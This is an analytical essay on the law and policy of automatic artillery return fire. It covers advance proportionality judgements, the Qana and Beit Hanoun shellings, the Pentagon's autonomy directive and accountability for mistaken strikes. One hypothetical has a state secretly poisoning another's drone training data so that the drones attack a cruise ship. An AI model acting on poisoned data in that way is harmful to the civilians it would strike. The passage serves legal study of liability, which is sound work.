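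Better tools raise the standard commanders are held to. TITAN is a ground station that combines reports from many sensors. If it can show a school beside the firing point, an officer who never learned to use its display may have failed to assess the available information in good faith. Ezekannagha raises this as an open question. She does not think the law obliges armies to buy any particular system, or commanders to accept every recommendation.

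Her argument depends on where the time pressure comes from. An enemy gun that will leave in three minutes creates a real deadline. But an army that fires within ten seconds because its software can do so has set its own deadline, and could hardly claim that a 30-second check was not feasible. Much of the checking, such as updating the list of schools, can also happen before the attack, so the short time after a shot does little to excuse an out-of-date list.

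Ezekannagha recommends five procedures for units that use such systems:

1. Check the stored information on a schedule, including target databases, communication links and the commander's guidance.
2. Name the people at each level of command who are responsible for managing the system, so that the task does not drift to other staff or to contractors.
3. Train each user to understand how the software applies distinction and proportionality, and to recognise faulty or missing information.
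4. State who may approve changes to the rules for choosing weapons, the estimates of civilian harm, the lists of protected places and the limits taken from the rules of engagement.
5. Repeat training and certification for targeting teams through the year, with exercises that test their legal judgement as well as their radios.

She warns that neglecting such procedures could cause repeated violations even if each commander acts in good faith. One wrong entry in a database of protected sites would affect every mission that relied on it.

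Fully automatic return fire would not meet Ezekannagha's requirement that operators be able to edit or override a fire command, because no operator would see the command before launch. A lawyer could answer that the commander exercises human judgement when setting the rule for return fire. This holds only if a commander can judge proportionality before knowing where the enemy will fire from.

### Judging proportionality in advance

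Armies already make part of the proportionality judgement in advance. Ezekannagha notes that a commander's attack guidance, which matches types of target to types of fire, is one way to apply proportionality. It is harder to say whether a judgement made in advance can cover a whole area for several days.

Suppose a zone has 100 map squares. Five each contain a small village, and nobody lives in the other 95. On average, the standard reply would kill four civilians in a village square and none in an empty one. If enemy crews chose squares at random, the average would be 0.2 civilian deaths per strike. If they set up in a village half the time, the average would be two.

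A commander who approved the zone because an average of 0.2 seemed acceptable would overlook two problems. The enemy chooses the squares, so the average could rise tenfold without any change in the rule. The law also applies to each attack separately, so harmless strikes on empty squares can't make up for an excessive one on a village. The commander could avoid both problems by excluding the five village squares and a margin around them from automatic fire.

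The margin depends partly on the radar's accuracy. If the radar's median error is 100 metres, and the errors follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction, half of the locations it reports will be off by more than 100 metres, 6 per cent by more than 200 and 0.2 per cent by more than 300. A 300-metre margin would therefore cover nearly all of the radar's errors. The commander would also have to add the scatter of the shells and the distance their fragments can travel.

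The judgement also becomes less reliable over time. If there is a 2 per cent chance each day that a displaced family moves into an empty farmhouse, the chance that somebody is living there is 13 per cent after a week and 45 per cent after a month. The military advantage of silencing a gun can also change, since it is greater when the gun is shelling a crowded base than when it is hitting an empty hillside.

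A commander can therefore judge proportionality in advance if the ground is empty and recently observed, and if the permission to fire automatically lasts only a short time. In a town, the expected harm can change from street to street and hour to hour, so only someone with current information can judge it.

### The shelling of Qana

In April 1996 Israel was fighting Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in southern Lebanon. About 800 civilians had taken shelter in a UN peacekeepers' compound in the village of Qana. On 18 April Hezbollah fighters fired a mortar from a position about 220 metres from the centre of the compound. Israeli artillery fired back, and its shells hit the compound and killed more than 100 people.

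Israel said that its gunners had aimed at the mortar and that some rounds had overshot. Prime Minister Shimon Peres said the army had not known that several hundred civilians were in the compound. Israel also blamed Hezbollah for firing from beside it.

The UN Secretary-General sent his military adviser, the Dutch major general Franklin van Kappen, to investigate. Van Kappen found two clusters of impacts about 140 metres apart, although Israeli officers had told him that all the guns were aimed at one point. He concluded that the fire had shifted from the mortar towards the compound during the shelling. Two Israeli helicopters and a drone had been in the area, although Israel had denied this. Van Kappen judged it "unlikely" that gross technical or procedural errors explained the shelling, but did not rule them out completely. Israel rejected this conclusion and still called the shelling a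 mistake.

The pattern of impacts is strong evidence that the fire was more than a few stray rounds. It is weaker evidence of intent, because a wrong coordinate or a badly corrected aim can also move fire from one place to another.

The fire at Qana shows how quickly advance permission can go out of date, although people ordered it and the case does not show what a machine would have done. The compound had been on maps for years, but the civilians arrived only after the Israeli operation began on 11 April. A rule written two weeks earlier would have treated the place as a small military post. A 300-metre margin around it would have stopped an automatic reply to that mortar, but the officer who then had to decide would still have needed to know who was inside.

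### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action from an operator. Such systems must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't ban them or require a person to approve each shot.

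Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Among other things, they check that the system can stay within a set time and area, and that it stops or asks an operator if it can't. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

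A system is semi-autonomous, and exempt from the review, if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive's definitions, an operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of targets is too broad. Automatic return fire against whichever mortar appears next would therefore count as autonomous, even if an officer had approved replies to "any mortar that fires from this valley."

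Another exemption covers supervised systems that engage equipment, not people, "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases and crewed vehicles. A system that shoots down rockets clearly qualifies. A system that strikes the launcher does not intercept an attack, so on the natural reading it needs the senior review.

The exemption's scope is open to some argument, however, because the directive's flow chart describes it without the word "intercept". A separate exemption, for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, also omits the word, so an official could argue that a battery protecting a robotic convoy may strike an enemy launcher without the review. Even then, an operator would have to be able to stop the engagement before it did unacceptable damage, which is difficult once a shell is in the air.

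The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines and unguided munitions. It therefore doesn't cover an ordinary shell, although a radar, computer and howitzer that together choose where to fire look much like an autonomous weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating such a chain as a weapon system in its own right and says this would require a new definition. Without one, a unit could connect several approved machines and argue that none of them was an autonomous weapon.

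### Revision in Washington

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. According to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, the order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego wrote to the defense secretary a week later. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. The safeguards he listed included geographic limits and the ability to terminate an attack, and both matter directly for return fire.

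The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

Congress may write some of the policy into law, which a defence secretary could not change alone. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes provisions in the annual defence bill that refer to human judgement without defining it. They would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

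On 1 October the Army's acting secretary called for quicker fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The phrase could cover anything from robotic launchers aimed by soldiers to guns that choose their own targets.

Written policy also has limited effect if project teams don't follow it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog agency, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small and some of the projects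 were at an early stage, but an army would need such monitoring to discover that a return-fire rule no longer suited the area it covered.

### Treaty talks and declarations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. In September 2026, their group of experts agreed on possible elements of a future instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on the convention's review conference that November to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

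The conference did not go that far. Members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but Russia obstructed stricter terms and the United States did not support binding rules, according to a Guardian account relayed by LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). These talks therefore seem unlikely to produce a new legal limit on automatic return fire before late 2028.

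The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions, set out more fully in its 2021 position, include limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and a ban on use where civilians are present.

The ICRC's proposal would prohibit automatic return fire against a sniper because the target is a person. It could allow automatic return fire against a howitzer in an empty area, since the target is an object, although the crew would probably die as well. The proposal's rule about civilians would exclude most inhabited areas. An army would be unable to return fire automatically at some targets, but this restriction fits the conclusion that proportionality is hard to judge in advance in inhabited areas.

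The U.S.-led Political Declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed since 2023, is not binding and does not specify when a machine may return fire. Its endorsers promise legal reviews, realistic testing, training against automation bias and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

### The proposed incidents agreement

Rival armies could also agree on how their machines should behave when they meet. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement in a paper for CNAS. They modelled it on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to stop dangerous behaviour at sea, such as simulating attacks on each other's ships. The two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents.

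Captains can interpret a general duty to be careful, but software needs exact instructions. An agreement about machines would therefore have to state details such as how close two uncrewed vessels may come and what each does next. States may be reluctant to reveal these rules because an enemy could exploit them. Compliance is also difficult to check, since a government can change its software overnight. An agreement could still help if it covered only behaviour that the other side can see.

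A 2018 agreement between the two Koreas banned artillery exercises within five kilometres of their land border and required two spoken warnings and two rounds of warning shots before either side used force there. An automatic reply within seconds would have broken these rules. The agreement did not prevent an exchange of fire between guard posts in May 2020, and both sides had abandoned it by June 2024.

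After Qana, Israel and Lebanon accepted an understanding that barred armed groups from launching attacks from populated areas and barred Israel from firing at civilians. A group representing five governments met to examine complaints. A similar group for automatic fire could compare both sides' radar records, but only after the shells had landed.

### Limits a commander can set

A commander who has authority to use automatic return fire can still restrict it much more tightly than the law or the Pentagon requires. For a base that is regularly under mortar fire, the limits might look like this:

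| Limit | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One uninhabited valley, no closer than 500 metres to any building | Keeps location errors and fragments away from civilians |
| Period | 12 hours, renewable only after a drone has searched the valley | Stops the permission from outlasting the information behind it |
| Weapon | The smallest guided shell that can disable a mortar | Reduces scatter and damage |
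| Number of rounds | Three for each location and 12 in total | Limits the harm from a false location and slows escalation |

The values are invented, and each limit has a drawback. Enemy crews may learn to fire from outside the valley, and three small shells may not silence a mortar. A guided shell's accuracy also doesn't help if the radar gives the wrong location for the mortar.

The system should return the decision to a person when the situation no longer matches what the commander had in mind. Suitable conditions include:

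- only one sensor has detected the shot, or two sensors disagree about where it came from
- the radar reports an unusual burst of firings, which may be false
- information about friendly troops or aircraft is more than a few seconds old
- the system can't fire within three minutes of the shot, by which time the mortar has probably left
- the system has used all of its rounds
- a ceasefire has begun, or talks about one are under way

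These conditions protect people only if the system holds fire until an officer replies. In the Soviet Perimeter system, silence from headquarters reportedly moved the process closer to a launch. A battery that fired whenever its officer failed to reply would have the same flaw, and officers often fail to reply when headquarters is busy or radios are jammed.

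## Who is accountable when the response is wrong

An automatic system can stay within every limit its commander set and still kill the wrong people. Somebody then has to answer for the deaths, and those responsible may be tempted to blame the equipment. The Israeli army blamed its equipment after it shelled a town in Gaza in 2006, even though people had ordered the fire.

### The shelling of Beit Hanoun

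At about 5.35 a.m. on 8 November 2006, an Israeli 155 mm shell hit a house in Beit Hanoun, a town of more than 35,000 people in the northern Gaza Strip. Eleven more landed nearby over the next half hour, some among people who had run into the street. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the high-level fact-finding mission to Beit Hanoun* counts 19 civilians killed or mortally wounded, all but one from the Athamna family. Human Rights Watch's *Israeli Artillery Shelling Since the IDF Withdrawal* puts the toll at 23.

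According to a military statement quoted by the news agency JTA, the gunners were shelling sites that Palestinian groups had used to launch rockets before, because "credible and specific intelligence information" indicated that the groups would use the area again. The fire was therefore proactive, not a response to a launcher that radar had just located. Human Rights Watch (2006) reports that the army admitted its information about rocket launches was a day old.

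By the military's account, one battery fired 24 shells at two targets. The first 12 landed on target, but six of the next 12 fell 450 metres away. The Israeli journalist Amos Harel reports in *IDF Inquiry* that investigators blamed an electronic card in Shilem, a radar guidance system the army had used for about 30 years. The card, which was five days old, gave the battery wrong coordinates. The investigators said nobody had seen this fault before, in Israel or abroad.

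The UN mission, led by Archbishop Desmond Tutu, doubted this account. It found that at least 12 shells had hit the neighbourhood, twice as many as the military said had gone astray, and found no evidence that any had first landed in a nearby field. Palestinian police experts believed the shells had come from two directions. If two batteries fired, one faulty card is a weaker explanation, unless both relied on the same radar. But the mission reached the town only 18 months after the shelling, Israel refused to cooperate with it, and the police experts came from one side of the conflict.

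### Why nobody faced charges

An internal inquiry under Major General Meir Kalifi passed its findings to Avichai Mandelblit, the Military Advocate General and the army's chief lawyer. About 15 months after the shelling, Mandelblit decided to take no legal action against anyone. He also saw "no need" for the military police investigation that human rights groups had demanded, according to The Independent's *Israeli military inquiry clears soldiers of killing 21*.

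Ynet News' *No investigation into deadly shelling of Beit Hanoun in 2006* reports that Mandelblit found no negligence. He reasoned that the fault was so rare that even the expert technicians did not know of it, so nothing linked any possible human error to the deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *Soldiers cleared in Beit Hanun probe* reports a narrower finding, that nobody had been "substantially or severely negligent", which leaves room for ordinary carelessness.

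Even if the card failed as the army described, the failure explains only why the shells landed in the wrong place. People decided to shell a site near a sleeping town, to use artillery and to keep firing for half an hour. The UN Human Rights Council's mission understood the army to mean that nobody who designed, built or operated a technology can be responsible when it malfunctions, and that position goes too far.

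People may also have skipped a check that would have caught the error. Haaretz journalists quoted by Human Rights Watch reported that the battery used range data from the night before, although procedure required a new setting each morning to allow for changes in the weather, and that nobody was watching where the shells fell. If the 12 shells landed at even intervals, an observer who saw the first one hit a house and stopped the guns within five minutes would have prevented nine or ten of the others. According to press reports cited by the UN mission, the army's inquiry recommended that people, as well as radar, track the impacts.

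The mission also gave weight to the army's reported decision, earlier in 2006, to cut the minimum distance between its targets and homes from 300 metres to 100. Fragments from a 155 mm shell can injure people up to 300 metres away. But by Israel's account, the target was 450 metres from the houses that were hit, so the old limit would not have protected them either. The change is better evidence of how much risk commanders accepted than of what caused these deaths.

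Mandelblit was judging a policy his own lawyers had reviewed, though they did not review each strike, and he had defended the shelling to Human Rights Watch in June 2006. The International Commission of Jurists (2022) lists this dual role of the Military Advocate General among the accountability failures of Israeli military justice. The army never published Kalifi's report or Mandelblit's. Tutu called the attack a possible war crime when he presented the mission's report in 2008, according to UN News' *Israeli attack on Beit Hanoun a possible war crime*.

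### Four kinds of responsibility

The army's statement dealt mainly with whether to prosecute individuals. A state can be responsible even if no soldier is guilty of a crime, and soldiers can deserve blame for lawful actions.

| Kind | Who answers | What an accuser has to show | What automation makes harder to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces carried out the strike, and the strike broke an international obligation | Whether a mistake was reasonable, when no official judged that particular shot |
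| Individual criminal liability | The person who ordered or carried out the strike | The person caused the harm with the required state of mind | What the person intended towards victims they did not know were there |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and a superior who controlled them knew or should have known but failed to act | That any subordinate committed a crime |
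| Moral blame | Anyone involved | The person could have foreseen the harm and acted differently | What each of many people knew and could have changed |

Carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime. The judges who convicted Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo held that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who approves automatic fire into a valley that seems empty has neither, but is much closer to criminal liability if they learn that families have moved back and leave automatic fire enabled.

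Command responsibility holds superiors liable for crimes they let their troops commit, even if they didn't order them. The doctrine is hard to apply to automatic fire because a machine cannot commit a crime. If a software fault causes a battery to shell a farmhouse, there may be no guilty subordinate, and prosecutors would then have to charge the commander directly for using the system unlawfully. The doctrine still applies if, for example, a programmer deliberately removes a hospital from the protected list and the commander finds out but does nothing.

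Distance can also help a commander's defence. In 2018 appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. An officer whose battery has lost contact with headquarters could make a similar argument, unless they had chosen a system that kept firing without contact.

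Automation may make it easier to prove what a commander should have known, because a system can record every strike. Seven months before the Beit Hanoun shelling, a shell killed an eight-year-old girl at home in the neighbouring town of Beit Lahiya. The army told Human Rights Watch that it had fired at open spaces and seen no shell go astray. Human Rights Watch argues that timely investigations of such strikes could have prevented the disaster at Beit Hanoun. A record of shells landing near homes would have made it harder for senior officers to say they had no warning.

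Prosecutors would still have to find a court whose law recognises the offence. The International Commission of Jurists criticises Israeli criminal law for not recognising command responsibility, among other shortcomings. Palestine later accepted the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction, but only over alleged crimes committed since June 2014.

### When a state makes an honest mistake

A state is normally responsible for what its armed forces do, even if soldiers exceed their orders. An injured state usually does not have to prove that anybody meant harm. It is less clear whether a state breaks the law when it uses force in self-defence because it honestly but mistakenly believes it is under attack.

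The best-known precedent is from 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake about whether an attack was under way, and Britain, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, Germany and Brazil seemed to agree. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the court ruled. The United States paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting liability. The case shows what several governments, many of them American allies, were willing to accept, but it did not settle the law.

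On one reading of the UN Charter, a state that responds to an attack that never occurred has used force unlawfully, even if it acted carefully and in good faith. Lawyers call this strict liability. It makes the victim's case simple and gives governments a strong reason to test their systems, but it also holds a state responsible when it did everything anyone could reasonably ask.

The alternative is to excuse a mistake that was honest and objectively reasonable, judged by what the state knew at the time. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic tentatively supports a limited excuse of this kind for on-the-spot reactions when there is no time to deliberate. Return fire can be just as rushed, but the excuse is hard to apply when a machine fires automatically, because an honest mistake depends on what somebody believed, and nobody holds any belief about the particular shot.

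A court would therefore have to look at the decisions the state made before the strike. A reasonable state would train any learning software on enough good data, test the system in realistic conditions and carry out a legal review. It would also make sure the system used force only when necessary and no more than the attack required. The state would have to show it had done all this, since the victim has no access to the state's software or test results.

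A stricter proposal in the legal literature asks for an "abundance of caution". Before using such a system, a state would also:

- demand a very high level of confidence in how it performs
- hire friendly hackers to try to break into it
- run it against an opposing autonomous system

The argument for these checks is that using force by mistake can start a war and AI systems are easy to deceive. An agreed standard might also help the victim state treat an accident as one. But almost no state practice supports the proposal. A government that fears a surprise attack may consider such testing optional, although its mistakes would be among the most dangerous.

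A state could also plead force majeure, which applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to obey the law. The plea fails if the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. An army that uses a radar known to report false locations would struggle to argue that the next false location was unforeseen. A fault in a newly replaced card might be unforeseen, but the army is responsible for its own maintenance.

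### A flawed system and a poisoned one

Two hypothetical cases show how much depends on the standard. Both involve armed underwater drones, like those in the earlier case of sonar and jamming.

In the first case, country A's drones patrol its coast with permission to fire missiles at the source of an attack or an imminent threat. The drones passed the military's standard tests. Two of country B's warships then sail lawfully through A's waters, and the drones misclassify the passage as preparation for an attack and sink the ships.

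Under the reasonable-mistake standard, investigators would ask why the drones misread the ships. The designers may have used too little data or made the software too sensitive, or an officer may have sent the drones into waters they were unsuited to, but the developers may never learn the cause. If A can show that it took proper care at each stage, it may not have broken the law, although it might still owe B compensation. After such an error, a reasonable state would withdraw the drones and test them again.

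In the second case, B secretly corrupts the data used to train A's drones to recognise threats. The drones mistake a cruise ship registered in country C and carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory.

A's responsibility depends partly on when B interfered. If B corrupted the data before A tested the drones, A is probably responsible, because a reasonable state would have protected the data and A's tests should have revealed the problem. If B broke in after careful testing, A has a better defence, provided its security was sound. A could also plead force majeure, but others could reply that anyone who gives a computer control of weapons should expect hackers to target it.

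| Standard for country A | Flawed drones | Data corrupted before testing | Drones hacked after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible, unless force majeure applies |
| Honest and reasonable mistake | Perhaps not responsible | Probably responsible | Perhaps not responsible |
| Abundance of caution | Probably responsible | Probably responsible | Probably responsible, unless security was very strong and the attack hard to foresee |

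B is also at fault. Interfering with A's drones probably violates A's sovereignty, and if B could foresee that the drones might fire at someone, C has a good argument that B caused an unlawful attack. But C has just lost a ship to A's missiles and may not know that B was involved. A would have to contact C at once, and perhaps show it evidence from inside the drones, before C retaliated against the wrong country.

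An artillery battery faces a simpler version of the same danger if an intruder deletes a school from its list of protected places. The army could call the resulting strike a reasonable mistake only if it showed that it had secured the list and checked it regularly.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think machines can cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what they control, meaning what they can predict and influence. A machine that learns from experience may come to follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either responsible for the result.

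Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame and rejected each. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commanding officer did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow argued that armies may fight only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

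The usual answer is that whoever sets the rules remains responsible. A person who fires a rifle blindfolded into a street cannot predict whom the bullet will hit, but is plainly responsible for hitting someone. Similarly, an officer who uses an unpredictable weapon has chosen to take the risk. People disagree over whether responsibility requires foreseeing the particular harm, or only its kind and rough likelihood.

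The case for holding the approving officer accountable is strong for automated return fire. Matthias described a responsibility gap for machines that learn, whereas a battery can follow a fixed rule. The officer still cannot know who will be near the enemy's next firing point, but ordinary artillery involves the same uncertainty. The gap is wider for a system that changes its own rules after the officer has approved it.

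In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) warn that it is dangerous to think machines can be responsible. People increasingly treat software as if it could deliberate and judge, and leaders who believe this may hand decisions to it more readily, then blame it for the results. In her Lieber Institute analysis, Ezekannagha similarly writes that accountability for counterfire "can only rest with humans". She adds that anyone reviewing an urgent strike must be able to trace who had the authority to order it.

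Holding people responsible does not guarantee that the right person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt calls a capable soldier in this position a "cooked apple" rather than a bad one, because the system has left the soldier without the information or the power to act responsibly. A private blamed for not cancelling an automatic shot within four seconds would be an obvious example.

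Automation is only one reason people escape punishment. The U.S. military disciplined nobody after the crew of the *Vincennes* misread working equipment, and nobody was disciplined over Beit Hanoun, where the equipment reportedly failed. Armies are often reluctant to punish their own people for mistakes in combat, and an equipment failure gives them another reason not to.

### Two errors under an advance control directive

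An advance control directive, in which a commander works out beforehand what a machine may do, puts into practice the idea that whoever sets the rules remains responsible. Devitt treats it as a kind of contract that lawyers can compare with what the machine did. It separates responsibility for functions the manufacturer designed from responsibility for behaviour the commander authorised. It also covers failures to act, such as when a robotic vessel passes a sinking boat without helping.

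A commander's signature alone would do little to establish responsibility. Devitt holds that commanders are morally responsible only if they made a free and informed decision and were capable of making it. In medicine, an advance directive carries more legal weight if the patient discussed it with experts over time rather than in a single conversation. It would likewise be hard to justify holding commanders responsible for the outcome if they received only selected facts or just ticked boxes.

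Suppose a directive allows a battery to return fire automatically, for 12 hours at a time, into one valley that a drone search has found empty. The battery's radar produces two false locations a day, and the valley makes up 1 per cent of the ground it watches. If the false locations are spread evenly, the battery has a 1 per cent chance of firing on one in each 12-hour period. One night it fires on a false location and kills a shepherd whom the drone search had missed.

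This error was foreseeable. If the directive stated the risk, the commander accepted it by signing, and the remaining question is whether that was reasonable. If the radar's test report gave the figure but the staff left it out of the directive, much of the blame moves to them. Without a directive, the commander and the staff could each claim that the other had known of the risk.

The example also shows how splitting approval among many officers can leave no one responsible for the total. With a 1 per cent risk in each of the year's 730 twelve-hour periods, the battery would fire at nothing about seven times. If ten officers took turns signing, each would have approved a series of 1 per cent risks, but none would have agreed to seven mistaken strikes. A more senior commander should therefore sign for the whole year, in a document that states the expected number of mistaken strikes.

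Now suppose the battery uses 155 mm shells and suffers the fault reported at Beit Hanoun, which nobody had seen in 30 years. The commander could not have predicted that a card would fail, but anyone can predict that shells will sometimes land in the wrong place, which is why artillery units check their settings and watch the impacts. A careful directive would require somebody to confirm the first impact before the battery fired again. It would also need a margin wider than 500 metres, because a shell that strays 450 metres and can injure people 300 metres away may harm someone 750 metres from the target.

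People may therefore call an error unforeseeable only because they described it too narrowly. But some errors do seem impossible to foresee, such as an enemy altering the digital map through a software weakness that no expert knew about. In such a case, it would be unfair to blame a commander who took every sensible precaution. Devitt accepts that a contract may not fully explain a machine's unexpected behaviour.

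When an automated response is wrong, the state can pay for the harm. The legal scholars Yaël Ronen and Rebecca Crootof have proposed making states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, so that victims would not have to identify a guilty person first. States have not adopted the idea. It would compensate victims' families, but it would not satisfy people who think that someone should always answer personally for a death.

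### Records of a decision

Investigators can apply these tests only if the system has kept the right evidence. Devitt wants machines under a directive to record both their internal processes and their surroundings for later review. For automatic return fire, the useful records would include:

| Record | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The radar's original measurements, as well as the location it calculated | Was there a shell? Did the software trace it correctly? |
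| The exact versions of the software, firing rule, map and protected list in use | Did the system follow its rule? Was the information out of date? |
| Each approval, with the name, the time and what the person could see | Who gave permission, for what area and how long, and what did they know? |
| Overrides, refusals and warnings | Could anyone have stopped the fire, and did anyone try? |
| Tests, repairs and replaced parts | Did anyone know about the fault or introduce it? |
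| Weapon settings and observed impacts | Did the shells land where the system aimed them? |

At Beit Hanoun, records like these could show what the card sent to the battery, when the crew last reset the range, and whether one battery fired or two.

Investigators can run the event again if they have exact copies of the software and the data. A fixed rule should produce the same order to fire. If it does not, a part failed or someone changed the records. A learning system is harder to examine because investigators need a copy of it as it was at the time of the event, and even then they may be unable to tell why it chose the target. Deeks and colleagues note that some learning software does not show how much weight it gave each piece of information. They argue that governments need systems that can list their reasons, because the UN Security Council, allies and the public will not accept that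 a country went to war "because the computer told us to".

Whether the records can be trusted depends on small details. If the radar's clock is 30 seconds ahead of the battery's, an officer's order to stop that came before the shot may appear to have come after it. The people under investigation should not be able to edit the log. Approval times also matter, because an officer who approved 400 missions in a row at two seconds each probably was not checking them, which is a sign of automation bias.

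Crew members on the *Vincennes* reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing steadily, as an airliner would after take-off. Without the recording, investigators would have found it much harder to show that the crew had misread a working system.

Observed impacts are the record an army is most likely to lack. Ezekannagha points out in her Lieber Institute analysis that the law of war imposes no general duty to assess the damage after every attack. If a battery fires automatically and nobody checks the results, it could hit the wrong place for weeks before anyone noticed. Commanders can create this record themselves by requiring a drone to photograph each place the system has shelled.

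Complete records are of little use to victims if only the army that fired can read them. The UN Human Rights Council's mission asked Israel several times for the two Beit Hanoun reports and received no reply. Governments have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since an enemy could learn from a radar log what the radar misses. They could let independent experts examine the records in confidence and publish only the findings.
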